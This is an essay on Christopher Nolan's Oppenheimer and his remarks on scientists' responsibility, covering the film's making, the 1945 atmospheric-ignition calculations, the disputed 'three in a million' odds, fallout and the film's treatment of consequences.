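# Christopher Nolan on scientists' responsibility: Oppenheimer, unforeseen consequences and AI

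## How Nolan came to make a film about Oppenheimer

Christopher Nolan is a British-American director and screenwriter who made *Memento*, *Inception*, *Interstellar*, *Dunkirk* and three Batman films. His *Oppenheimer* (2023) is about J. Robert Oppenheimer, the American physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In interviews about the film, Nolan has repeatedly raised the question of what responsibility scientists have for what they create, and he has said that artificial intelligence researchers now ask themselves the same question.

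*Oppenheimer* runs for three hours, and much of it consists of people talking in offices and hearing rooms. It cost about $100 million and earned $1 billion worldwide, according to *Christopher Nolan*, an interview that the British Film Institute published in early 2024. Nolan's next film, *The Odyssey* (2026), has earned over $1.8 billion. He told an audience that while writing its ending he "suddenly found a bit of Oppenheimer in there", as GamesRadar+ reported in *Christopher Nolan confirms what we all suspected*.

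Nolan based the *Oppenheimer* script on *American Prometheus* (2005), a Pulitzer Prize-winning biography of more than 700 pages by Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin. Sherwin had spent 25 years on the research.

### Oppenheimer's life

Oppenheimer studied at Harvard, Cambridge and Göttingen in the 1920s and then built up a physics programme at Berkeley. In the 1930s he moved in left-wing circles that included communists. He always denied having joined the Communist Party, but the FBI was watching him well before he took charge of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb. The laboratory was part of the Manhattan Project, the secret US-led programme originally intended to get an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did. On 16 July 1945 the project set off the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in the Trinity test. In August the United States dropped atomic bombs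 on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing as many as 200,000 people.

The war made Oppenheimer a celebrity. He ran the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and argued that an international authority, not individual states, should control atomic energy. He also opposed the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its power from fusing light atoms and can be about a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. In 1953 a former congressional aide told the FBI that Oppenheimer was a Soviet spy, and President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information. Oppenheimer fought the suspension of his security clearance through 19 days of hearings, but the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance in 1954, which ended his work for the government.

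Mecklin (2023) interviewed Nolan for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project scientists and engineers. Mecklin writes that the records suggest the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954 mainly because he opposed the hydrogen bomb, not because he was disloyal. The commission gave him its Enrico Fermi Award in 1963, four years before his death, but did not restore the clearance. The ruling stood until December 2022, seven months before Nolan's film opened, when Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm announced that her department had vacated it because the commission had reached it through a flawed process that broke its own regulations (Department of Energy, *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, 2022).

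### From a pop song to *Tenet*

Nolan has explained many times how he came to this subject, nearly always in the same order, which probably makes the process sound tidier than it was. When BAFTA (2024) asked him what the catalyst was, he said there hadn't been one, only a lot of different things along the way.

The first of them was fear of nuclear war, which Nolan told Mecklin was the biggest fear he and his friends had at 12, 13 and 14, when he was growing up in Britain. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament was at its peak, and protesters had gathered at Greenham Common, the air base where the Americans were stationing cruise missiles. *Threads* and *The Day After* depicted nuclear war on television, and Raymond Briggs's *When the Wind Blows* did so in print. In 1985 the singer Sting released "Russians", a song with a line about Oppenheimer's "deadly toy". Nolan thinks he first heard Oppenheimer's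 name in that song, long before he knew much about the man.

At some point in the following decades, Nolan learned something that changed his interest. Before the Trinity test, the scientists at Los Alamos had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth, and they had not been able to rule it out completely. Whatever their calculation showed, Nolan was struck that they had such a doubt, however small, and pushed the button anyway. He told Mecklin that this was "a responsibility that nobody else in the history of the world had ever faced".

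In the same answer he called it the most dramatic situation in the history of the world, and the two descriptions are hard to separate in anything he says about the film. He told Mecklin that he does not make films to send a message and that he made this one because the story fascinated him. There is no reason to doubt this, but what fascinated him was a decision that a few people made on behalf of everyone else, so responsibility was part of the story whether or not he meant to raise it.

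Nolan first used the fact in *Tenet* (2020), a science-fiction thriller whose hero has to prevent an attack on the present from the future. A scientist generations from now invented the weapon, came to regret it, and hid it in the past, and another character compares her to Oppenheimer before Trinity. Nolan told Scriptnotes, a podcast about screenwriting, that he needed a strong and understandable analogy for a very complicated idea, and that he expected to cut the lines because they were too much dialogue. He kept them after screening the film for people, who seized on Oppenheimer's name and could tell the story was real even if they had never heard it.

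*Tenet* also left Nolan with what he called "a hanging question", which he put to Mecklin as whether you can get the toothpaste back in the tube. His own answer was that you can't. A government can dismantle a bomb or close a laboratory, but once people know that a thing is possible and roughly how it works, no decision can undo that knowledge. The fictional scientist in *Tenet* could use time travel to send her discovery to another time, but Oppenheimer had no such option.

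Robert Pattinson, one of the actors in *Tenet*, then gave him a book of Oppenheimer's post-war speeches when the shoot ended. Nolan found them terrifying. Oppenheimer had helped to release something that nobody could withdraw, and he was explaining to audiences in the 1950s how it might be controlled, at a time when the threat was still, as Nolan told Mecklin, "so new". Nolan thinks later generations have lost some of that fear, because decades of policy statements and philosophical discussion have made the idea of Armageddon feel more acceptable than it should. Part of his aim was to set that discussion aside and get "back to basics about the bomb".

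### Finding a way into the book

Nolan still needed a source he could trust. He writes his scripts before any studio has bought them, so he has no legal department and needs an authority for his facts, he told Scriptnotes. Charles Roven, who had produced the Batman films with Nolan and Nolan's wife, Emma Thomas, knew the people who held the rights to *American Prometheus* and suggested during a weekend together that Nolan read it. Nolan read it a couple of times without taking notes, then spent a long while thinking about what had stayed with him.

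Nolan told the BFI that two details caught his attention immediately. The first was how deep Oppenheimer's communist associations went. Nolan had known the story as one of a scientist caught up in McCarthyism, the anti-communist campaign of the early 1950s, but found that Oppenheimer, though not a party member, really had been exploring communist ideas. The second was that Oppenheimer and his brother used to go camping around Los Alamos, which meant that an enormous military-industrial project had ended up in a place he happened to love. Nolan allows that the bomb might have come without Oppenheimer, but says that in the world we actually live in, it took an individual to bring it about. The film's treatment of responsibility as something a person carries depends a good deal on that view, which is open to challenge. Nolan himself told BAFTA that the Manhattan Project touched the lives of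 about 600,000 Americans, nearly all of whom had no idea what they were working on.

Thomas's doubts were more practical. She thought the biography was great but dry, and could not see how it would become a summer blockbuster until she read the script. Nolan had some practice in condensing a life into a film. Years earlier he had written a screenplay about the aviator and businessman Howard Hughes, which he had to abandon when Martin Scorsese's *The Aviator* went ahead first.

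There was another difficulty, and one of his teenage sons pointed it out. When Nolan told him what he was writing, the boy replied that nobody worried about nuclear weapons any more. Nolan decided that he could not count on viewers arriving with the dread he had grown up with. The film would have to produce it, and he told the BFI that he tried to "infect" the audience through the way the characters behave. (Russia invaded Ukraine while he was making the film, and he says his son had stopped asking the question by the time it came out.)

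### A script in the first person

Nolan wanted viewers to live through events with Oppenheimer, but without a voiceover, the usual device for that. He told Scriptnotes that he was stuck until he thought of writing the stage directions in the first person. The screenplay therefore has "I sit down" instead of "Oppenheimer sits down". Its first page describes a gaunt face with its eyes shut, followed by "my eyes open".

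A screenplay is supposed to describe only what an audience will see and hear, but a writer using the first person can easily start reporting thoughts that no camera could record. To make sure he wasn't doing this, Nolan wrote almost the whole first act in the usual third person, satisfied himself that it worked, and then converted it to the first person without changing anything else. He showed the result without explanation to his brother Jonathan, also a screenwriter, who was quarantining in the same house. Jonathan said it worked, and that Nolan had finally found a way to get people to read the stage directions.

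Those pronouns don't appear on screen, but Nolan told Empire that they reminded him and everyone else on the production whose point of view each scene belonged to. He also gave the magazine a moral reason for the choice: "I didn't want to sit by him and judge him." He said judging was more the business of documentary, political theory or the history of science. He wanted viewers to face the dilemmas alongside Oppenheimer, knowing what Oppenheimer knew at the time. In the Motion Picture Association's *Christopher Nolan on Detonating Myths & Baring Humanity in "Oppenheimer"*, he says his aim was to invite "understanding rather than judgment".

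A viewer who sees only what Oppenheimer saw learns his reasons directly and other people's at second hand, and never sees the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because Oppenheimer never saw them. Nolan added a second viewpoint. The first-person scenes are in colour, under the title "Fission", and he intercut them with a black-and-white strand, "Fusion", which follows Lewis Strauss, the official who orchestrated the 1954 case against Oppenheimer and had to defend his own record before the Senate in 1959. Nolan calls this strand the more objective one. It shows Oppenheimer from outside, and not flatteringly. But Strauss's quarrel with him is partly personal and partly about the hydrogen bomb, so the strand corrects the picture of Oppenheimer, but the viewer learns little from it about the people the bombs killed.

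### From Trinity to Hiroshima

The first-person method matters most at the centre of the film, in the Trinity test. In August 2023 Terry Gross of the American radio programme *Fresh Air* asked Nolan how it felt to film the scientists applauding after the test, knowing what followed. "I felt lost in the excitement of it," he said, according to the transcript on WFDD. He said that this was the intention, and that he wanted the audience to spend the first part of the film hoping the bomb would work.

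In the film, the scientists have built a town in the middle of nowhere and spent years and billions of dollars on a single device. They believe they are in a race with the Nazis, and all their work depends on one night's test in the desert. Nolan refused to use computer graphics for the explosion because he thinks audiences sense that such images are animation and feel safe. His crew instead filmed real blasts of petrol, magnesium and black powder, some of them at night in front of the actors, who watched from bunkers. He wanted the bomb to be "the most beautiful and most terrifying thing simultaneously".

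The film then reaches what Nolan calls the pivot, from the successful test to "the actual use of the weapon" on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The audience stays with Oppenheimer and learns of the bombings when he does. Viewers who wanted the test to succeed a few minutes earlier can't easily claim that they opposed the bomb all along. This is a fairer way to show how capable people come to build such a weapon than signaling disapproval from the first scene. The order also fits Nolan's idea of how science works. He told Gross that scientists cannot map everything out in theory beforehand, and that "the real knowledge comes from experimentation". In this case, they learned some of it only after they had the bomb.

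In the same interview, though, Nolan goes further than his film needs to when he says that Oppenheimer and his colleagues "had no choice". He means the race against Germany, which was a powerful reason to build the bomb for most of the project. That reason was gone by the Trinity test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier. Japan was still fighting, and the scientists carried on.

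## The "near zero" scene and the calculation behind it

The doubt that first drew Nolan to Oppenheimer takes up only a few lines of the film. Shortly before the Trinity test, General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, asks Oppenheimer what the physicist Enrico Fermi meant by "atmospheric ignition". Oppenheimer explains that it had briefly looked as if the bomb's chain reaction might never stop and would set fire to the air. He adds that three years of research support this only as the most remote possibility. Groves asks how remote, and Oppenheimer says the chances are "near zero". When Oppenheimer asks what he wants from theory alone, Groves replies that zero would be nice.

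The "near zero" exchange is funny because both men are being reasonable. When Terry Gross raised it on *Fresh Air*, she said the scientists had really been convinced the atmosphere would not catch fire. Nolan did not dispute that, but answered that they could not eliminate the possibility completely by theory alone, according to the WFDD transcript. He said he "wanted to be in that room" and to take the audience there for the moment when they pushed the button.

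Nolan's claim, then, is about what a calculation could exclude in July 1945.

### Teller's question

In 1942 Oppenheimer and a small group of theorists met at Berkeley to work out whether an atomic bomb was possible. Such a bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. One of the group, Edward Teller, was already more interested in the hydrogen bomb, which he called the Super. He thought the heat of a fission bomb might set off fusion in a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He then had to ask whether the fusion could spread to the air outside the vessel, since air is mostly nitrogen and nitrogen nuclei can fuse too.

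Oppenheimer took the question seriously enough to travel by train to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton was on holiday there and drove him to a lake where they could talk in private. The nuclear physicists Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Oppenheimer left from Berkeley in the summer of 1942. The science writer Philip Ball writes in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* that he left from Los Alamos in July 1943. The earlier date seems more likely, because Hans Bethe, who was at Berkeley, remembered Teller's question and Oppenheimer's trip as part of the same episode.

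Bethe had worked out the main fusion reactions in the sun, so he was the obvious person to check the idea, and he did so while Oppenheimer was away. In a 1991 interview, he recalled finding it "incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei would penetrate each other and react. Teller quickly agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned (the journalist John Horgan reprints the whole exchange in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, 2023). In 1982 Bethe said more strongly that he hadn't believed it "from the first minute". He had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures.

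Teller still had another physicist, Emil Konopinski, go over the problem at Los Alamos. By July 1945 Bethe had stopped thinking about it. At Trinity he worried instead that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, would fail. To relieve the tension, Fermi offered bets on whether the test would set the atmosphere on fire, and Bethe thought a few people might have accepted.

James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, was less calm than Bethe. He wrote afterwards that the flash was so bright and lasted so long that he first thought the atmosphere really had caught fire, as people had been joking it might a few minutes earlier.

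### How the air could burn, and why it doesn't

The fullest account of the physics is a secret Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They finished it in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so it can't have reassured anyone in the bunkers, although the wartime reasoning was probably similar.

The process they were worried about starts with the bomb heating a volume of air until its nitrogen nuclei are moving very fast. Nuclei repel each other because they carry positive charge, but at a high enough speed some will get close enough to fuse. The most productive reaction creates a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), millions of times as much energy as a typical chemical reaction. The alpha particle then collides with other nuclei and transfers energy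 to them. If they become hot enough to fuse too, the burning can spread.

Meanwhile the hot air is losing energy. Some of the nuclei's energy passes to the electrons around them, and electrons that swerve past nuclei give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these, so they escape and take their energy with them. The fire can therefore spread only if each new region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy to radiation. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller expressed the margin as a ratio, which they called the safety factor:

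safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

Above 1, the fire goes out. Below 1, it spreads.

No one had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, whatever their speed. Even then, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air got hotter, and they found its minimum of about 1.6 disquieting.

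That low point comes at a temperature of roughly 10 MeV, more than 100 billion degrees Celsius. A nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke. To bring even a sphere of air 57 metres in radius up to the dangerous temperature, a fission bomb would have to burn more than a thousand tonnes of material with perfect efficiency and put all the energy into the air. The authors thought that at most about 1 per cent would be available for that. They also found a further loss that sets in when the heated volume is large. The radiation then collides with hot electrons on its way out and carries off some of their energy too. (This is called Compton scattering, after the same Arthur Compton.)

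This argument is strong, but the paper does not present it as entirely certain. The abstract says both that a self-propagating reaction was not "likely" and that a chain reaction in air was "impossible". The paper ends by allowing for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and it calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had too little experimental support.

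Other physicists did that work. In the early 1950s a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion and found it less likely than Teller and his co-authors had assumed. One of the young experimenters, Alexander Zucker, said that nobody told them directly why the measurements mattered. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit and his group to redo the whole analysis, and they reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that making the planet burn would take an ocean with twenty times its actual deuterium and a bomb of 20 million megatons or more. The largest bomb ever exploded, in a Soviet test in 1961, yielded 50 megatons.

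### Three in a million

The figure people usually attach to this story, three in a million, comes from a 1959 article about Compton by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, and not from any of these calculations. In her account, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had come out at more than about three in a million. The calculation gave "slightly less", and the work continued. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* includes the passage. Three in a million was therefore Compton's limit, and Buck did not give the number the calculation produced.

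Later writers have often misreported Compton's odds. Horgan and Smith, in *Scientists Debunk the Scariest Scene in Oppenheimer*, both give them as slightly less than "one in three million", which is a ninth of Buck's figure. Smith thinks the film's "near zero" probably comes from those odds.

Buck's version is also doubtful. Ball points out in Nautilus that many of Compton's remarks in her article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which makes it hard to know how much of the interview took place. Bethe believed she had completely misunderstood Compton. He also said Compton had never seen the calculations that settled the matter, so the danger was still on Compton's mind years later.

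In 1975 a radiation physicist, Horace Dudley, repeated the three-in-a-million figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Bethe wrote to the magazine to deny that there had ever been such a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities," he wrote; "it is simply impossible."

### What the film changed

In the film, Oppenheimer takes Teller's calculation to Albert Einstein. That meeting never happened, and Compton, the man he actually consulted, does not appear in the film. Einstein had no part in the Manhattan Project, and Wiescher and Langanke add that he knew little about nuclear reactions, so he would have been an odd choice. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reports that Nolan admitted the substitution to the *New York Times* and explained that Einstein is "the personality people know". The invented meeting also sets up the film's last scene, in which the two men talk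 again.

The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reproduces, says the film also changes the order of events. Teller did raise the danger at Berkeley, but after presenting his ideas about the Super, which the film postpones until much later. Without the Super, his question seems unprompted, and an audience could easily take it for a discovery about the atomic bomb itself.

Nolan told the *New York Times* journalist Dennis Overbye that the film was his own interpretation of Oppenheimer's life and that he hadn't wanted to make a documentary, though he also thought it "much more accurate than people will imagine" (Overbye (2023), in *Most important person who ever lived*). That claim is about half right when it comes to the risk of igniting the atmosphere. The fear, the bets and the trip to get a second opinion are real. But the film has Groves learn of the danger just before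 the test, three years after Bethe had looked into it, which makes the question seem still open.

### Does the scene overstate the doubt?

Several physicists and historians think the scene exaggerates the danger. Smith writes that by the morning of the test everyone knew they were not about to destroy the world. Richard Rhodes, who wrote *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, told Smith that Teller had left out important factors, such as how much the fuel would have to be compressed as well as heated. If they are right, the film's most suspenseful moment depends on a mistake that Bethe had corrected in 1942.

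There is a good reply to this, and it doesn't depend on Bethe being wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the chance of a disaster, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory could be inadequate, the model could leave something out, or somebody could have slipped in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

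P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

and the expert has supplied only P(X | A). Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one in a thousand that the disaster happens if it does. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. A verdict of "impossible" doesn't escape this, because it only sets P(X | A) to zero.

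Their best example comes from Los Alamos. Its designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of March 1954 to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They were expert physicists who understood the theory and knew the work was extremely dangerous, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb, which turned out to supply most of the energy.

This is a good defence of Nolan's line of dialogue. In 1945 nobody had measured the relevant reaction, and Wiescher and Langanke say that for this reason the scientists could not call ignition impossible. Teller wrote to Fermi that October that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with the Super, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts. He was promoting the Super at the time, so he had a motive for the comparison, but he doesn't sound as if he thought the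 question had been nonsense. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe, after decades of being asked about it, was playing down how much concern there had been.

This argument gives less support to the staging of the scene. Ord and his co-authors show that an argument can't bring a risk down to zero, but they don't show that this risk was considerable. The margins were enormous, and the physicists had chosen their assumptions to make the danger look worse, so only a very large error that understated the danger would have mattered. "Near zero" fairly describes what they knew, but the staging suggests that they went into the bunkers feeling that they were gambling with the planet, which isn't accurate for most of them.

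Groves is still right to want a better answer, because of what was at stake. The philosopher Huw Price states the principle in Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A small calculation shows how much difference this makes. It is only an illustration, since it uses Compton's supposed limit, and Bethe denied that any such probability existed. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, and

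0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900

On Buck's account, Compton was prepared to accept a risk equivalent, on average, to 6,900 deaths. This excludes future generations, whose loss Ord and colleagues think may well be the greatest part of such a disaster. The garbled figure of one in three million would give about 770 deaths. Price, writing about AI, takes the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. The limit Buck attributes to Compton is thirty times higher.

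### Fallout

Trinity did produce dangerous radioactive fallout, and the scientists had at least some warning of it. In April 1945 two theorists studying the test's possible health hazards told Oppenheimer that the hot air rising from the explosion might produce a thunderstorm. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also wrote that the radioactivity might be catastrophic for the whole world even if the nitrogen stopped burning within a few hundred metres.

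Wiescher and Langanke note that the original analysis also missed a reaction in which the many neutrons released by a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction cannot ignite the atmosphere, but by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the air.

Los Alamos was still working on basic questions about radioactive contamination after the war. In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, Reines (1947) set out to estimate how many bombs it would take to contaminate the air. In another report, *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*, Reines reviewed the evidence on what determines how far contamination from a tower burst spreads.

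On *Fresh Air*, Gross asked Nolan whether the scientists had understood what radiation would do to them and to the people living nearby, whom nobody had told about the test. Nolan said the secrecy had been too strict to tell them. He believed the scientists had warned the state's governor of a possible emergency evacuation, without being able to explain why. On how much they understood, he mentioned later footage of Teller describing how efficiently hydrogen bombs could dig a canal. Gross pointed out that nobody would ever be able to go near the canal again.

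Nolan used fallout as his example when he said that real knowledge comes from experiment. The scientists knew the theory, he said, but science keeps correcting itself and "has to interact with the real world". This describes fallout better than ignition, because no one would have been left to correct the theory if the atmosphere had caught fire. Scientists could learn from the people who survived fallout, many of whom had never agreed to take part. Gross mentioned a new study which found that radiation from Trinity had reached 46 states and parts of Canada and Mexico. Nolan replied that the hydrogen bomb tests that followed were far larger, and blamed "an incomplete understanding".

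## Why Nolan says the story has no easy answers

Physicists could work out whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but most of the questions Nolan finds in Oppenheimer's life are harder. When the film came out in July 2023, he repeatedly told interviewers that he had no answers to them.

Nolan told Mecklin that there are "no simple answers" to the problem the story raises, and that anyone who claims to have one is ignoring part of it. He told Maria Streshinsky of *WIRED* that the story is "all impossible questions" and that it was essential to leave some of them "rattling in people's brains". He gave an example to the news agency AFP, reported in Prothom Alo's *'Oppenheimer' a warning to world on AI, says director Nolan* (2023). Oppenheimer argued for international control of nuclear weapons, hoping it would lead to peace. Many people would now reply that the weapons have kept the world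 fairly stable because each side fears the other's retaliation. Nolan doesn't find this reassuring, but he thinks it shows how hard the dilemma is.

The AFP example is the most useful of these remarks because evidence could in principle settle it. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. We would expect this if deterrence works, but it could also happen if deterrence works badly and we have been lucky, and one run of history is not enough to tell which. The other remarks are partly about filmmaking. Nolan told Streshinsky that the endings of *Inception* and *Oppenheimer* are related, and viewers still argue about the ending of *Inception*. When he calls a question impossible, he may mean that nobody can answer it, or that the film is better if it leaves the question open.

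### A cautionary tale without a message

Nolan denies that he makes films to send a message, and he told Andersen, in *Christopher Nolan on the Promise and Peril of Technology*, that his films are "not didactic". Yet he calls Oppenheimer's story a cautionary tale with lessons in it, and he told Mecklin that restating the danger of nuclear weapons was "absolutely part of the intention".

These statements are more consistent than they seem. A film can warn people about a danger without telling them what to do about it. Nolan said roughly this when he told AFP that the story offers no easy answers, but "it shows the dangers". I would still call that a message, though a short one, but he declines to propose a policy in the film.

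Nolan has some views on policy himself. Mecklin asked whether making the film had changed how he thought about nuclear weapons, and Nolan said that for a while the research had made them seem more ordinary, as he compared atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs and one death toll with another. He came to think that getting used to them was the real danger. He is now most frightened by talk of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, because he expects a nuclear war to start with one of those and grow. He thinks this is far more likely than a war started by bombers receiving the wrong signal. On this point he disagrees with Oppenheimer, who had talked to the army about using such weapons to bring "battle back to the battlefield".

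### The scientists' reasons

Nolan says the race against Germany left the scientists no choice. Many of the leading physicists at Los Alamos had fled the Nazis, and they knew that Werner Heisenberg and other former colleagues had stayed behind. If they refused to build a bomb, Hitler might become the only leader who had one. That was a strong reason to build it, but they could still have refused.

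According to Nolan, the scientists also kept telling the government that they had revealed a fact of nature when they split the atom, not invented something, so other people were bound to find it too. That is true of fission, but much less true of the bomb, because building one by 1945 depended on people choosing to put in a huge effort. The work took hundreds of thousands of Americans, and Nolan told Streshinsky that Churchill's government gave the Americans everything it had because Britain lacked the resources to finish the job.

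Nolan is most troubled by the argument for using the bomb. He told Andersen that Oppenheimer seemed to believe people would not really understand the weapon until somebody used it. Nolan calls this "a pretty extreme rationalization" and says the story is full of such "mental gymnastics". He compares it with a rumour that the inventor Nikola Tesla had sketched a death ray so powerful that war would end if both sides had it. Nolan thinks Oppenheimer was very ethical, but that people as clever as he was "can find a way to make anything make sense".

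Oppenheimer had a serious argument for using the bomb. He reasoned that a later war fought with many bombs would be far worse than anything one bomb could do in 1945, and that governments would act to prevent that war only if they grasped what the weapon does, which they wouldn't from a report. But this doesn't explain why teaching the lesson required bombing a populated city, or why it required bombing two. It also assumes that the lesson would last. Nolan's account of the decades since suggests it didn't, because he says people can only stay frightened of one thing for so long before they start worrying about another. The best evidence on Oppenheimer's side is that nobody has dropped an atomic bomb on a city since 1945, although deterrence could also explain that.

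### Candour and international control

After the war, Oppenheimer tried to limit what he had helped to start. Nolan told Streshinsky that Oppenheimer's word for what was needed was "candor". As the hydrogen bomb programme sped up, Oppenheimer said in speeches that he wished he could tell people what he knew, but couldn't. If they knew it, he said, they would understand that countries had to share information to avoid destroying the world. He hoped that the United Nations would become powerful and saw international control of atomic energy as the only way to secure peace.

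Oppenheimer was in an awkward position because the facts he needed to make his case were secret. The public had to take his word, which carried weight partly because the government trusted him with those secrets.

Nolan told the BFI that scientists had never won a war before, and that people now looked to men like Oppenheimer to tell them how to manage the discovery. But Oppenheimer soon became inconvenient to the policy makers. Nolan stresses that he was practical and worked from inside the establishment, "but he still got crushed". He concludes that nobody was ever going to let the scientists decide how to regulate the bomb.

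This makes the failure of international control sound too much like the defeat of one man. The United States took a plan to the United Nations in 1946, and the Soviet Union would not accept it. Oppenheimer was then near the height of his fame, and he kept his security clearance for another seven years. The main obstacle was distrust between the two governments, which kinder treatment of Oppenheimer would not have changed. But Kai Bird, co-author of the biography, thinks the 1954 hearing did frighten scientists away from politics, and Nolan agrees that it had a chilling effect. Nolan adds that scientists now often argue about policy in public, where they feel they have to simplify what they know, instead of giving expert advice.

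### "I believe we did"

The last scene returns to a conversation between Oppenheimer and Einstein beside a pond in Princeton in 1947. The audience has already watched it from a distance with Strauss, who is convinced they are talking about him. *The Troubling Reverberations at the End of Oppenheimer, Explained*, an article in *Vulture*, describes what they actually say. Einstein tells Oppenheimer that it is now his turn to deal with the consequences of his achievement, and that when the establishment has punished him enough, it will give him awards, more for its own sake than for his. Oppenheimer then reminds Einstein of the ignition calculations and the fear that a chain reaction might destroy the world. Einstein asks what of it. "I believe we did," says Oppenheimer. Missiles rise through the clouds, fire spreads across the Earth, and Oppenheimer closes his eyes.

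In the exchange, Einstein takes "chain reaction" to mean burning air, but Oppenheimer means an arms race, in which one country's bomb gives its rival a reason to build one, and the rival's bomb gives the first country a reason to build more. The ignition scare matters to the film, even though Bethe had ruled out ignition in 1942, because it becomes a metaphor for the arms race that did happen.

The comparison is weak because governments, unlike nitrogen nuclei, can decide to stop. Nolan has more or less conceded this. He told the BFI that almost 90 per cent of warheads have gone since 1967 and that "despair is not the appropriate response", although it is very dramatic. His figure fits the American stockpile, which peaked that year, but the worldwide fall is somewhat smaller. The danger is still very large. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), published for the anniversary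 of Nagasaki, put the total at more than 12,500 warheads in nine countries.

The scene also gives Oppenheimer a lot of hindsight. In 1947 only the United States had the bomb, and the first Soviet test was two years away. Nolan described the period when Oppenheimer hoped for international control as "a very optimistic moment", so the despair by the pond probably comes more from the film than from what Oppenheimer felt at the time.

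*Vulture* asked Nolan whether he had expected such a bleak reading. He said he had hoped for a reaction that strong but had not intended that specific one. He wanted "troubling reverberations" that would be different for each viewer. He left less room for interpretation about Oppenheimer's effect on the world in Business Insider India's *Christopher Nolan says the ending of 'Oppenheimer' drives home the idea* (2023). There he said that everything in the film builds to the ending, and that he designed it to make clear that Oppenheimer changed the world irrevocably and that we will always live in his world.

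### Were the consequences unintended?

When *Variety* asked Nolan why the film doesn't show the bombings, he said he had wanted to show a man getting a clearer picture of "the unintended consequences of his actions", The Independent reported. The phrase doesn't suit Hiroshima, because Los Alamos was building a weapon for use in the war and the military had criteria for where to use it. *Is Christopher Nolan still telling the story of Oppenheimer in The Odyssey?*, an essay from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes these criteria. The target had to be a large urban area, more than three miles across, that earlier firebombing had largely spared, so that the damage would be easy to measure. Oppenheimer attended some of the meetings about targets. He did not control the decision or know exactly when the attack would come, but he knew the target would be a city.

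"Unintended" fits the arms race much better than the deaths in Hiroshima, since Oppenheimer and many of his colleagues campaigned to prevent an arms race. But they campaigned because they foresaw it, and treating "unintended" as "unforeseen" lets people off too lightly. If the scientists foresaw a harm and carried on, they owe an explanation of why the risk was worth taking, whereas if they could not have foreseen it, we can only ask whether they looked hard enough. For the deaths in Hiroshima, they have to defend the act itself.

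In TheWrap's *Christopher Nolan Explains One of 'Oppenheimer's Most Disturbing Scenes*, Nolan says the film is about "the delayed onset of consequences that people often forget". He builds this delay into the sound. At Trinity, the audience sees the explosion well before hearing it. When Oppenheimer gives his victory speech at Los Alamos, the noise of the cheering crowd drops out and then comes crashing back. "Delayed" describes the bombings and the arms race better than "unforeseen", because both came later without being a surprise.

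### The missing victims

Critics most often fault the film for never showing what the bombs did to the people under them. The *Bulletin* essay argues that Nolan's abstract images leave the weapon "in the realm of the theoretical". In The Conversation's *Oppenheimer is a disappointment and a lost opportunity*, a historian of the survivors writes that the film repeats the dominant American account, in which building the bomb was morally fraught but necessary. The director Spike Lee liked the film but wanted a few more minutes on what happened in Japan.

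Nolan answered in a public conversation with Bird, reported in The Playlist's *'Oppenheimer': Christopher Nolan Explains Why The Japanese Perspective Wasn't Portrayed*. He said that Oppenheimer heard about Hiroshima on the radio, like the rest of America, and that this was one reason he wanted to tell the story subjectively. His other reason was that leaving something out can give it more power, just as a horror film stops being frightening when it shows too much.

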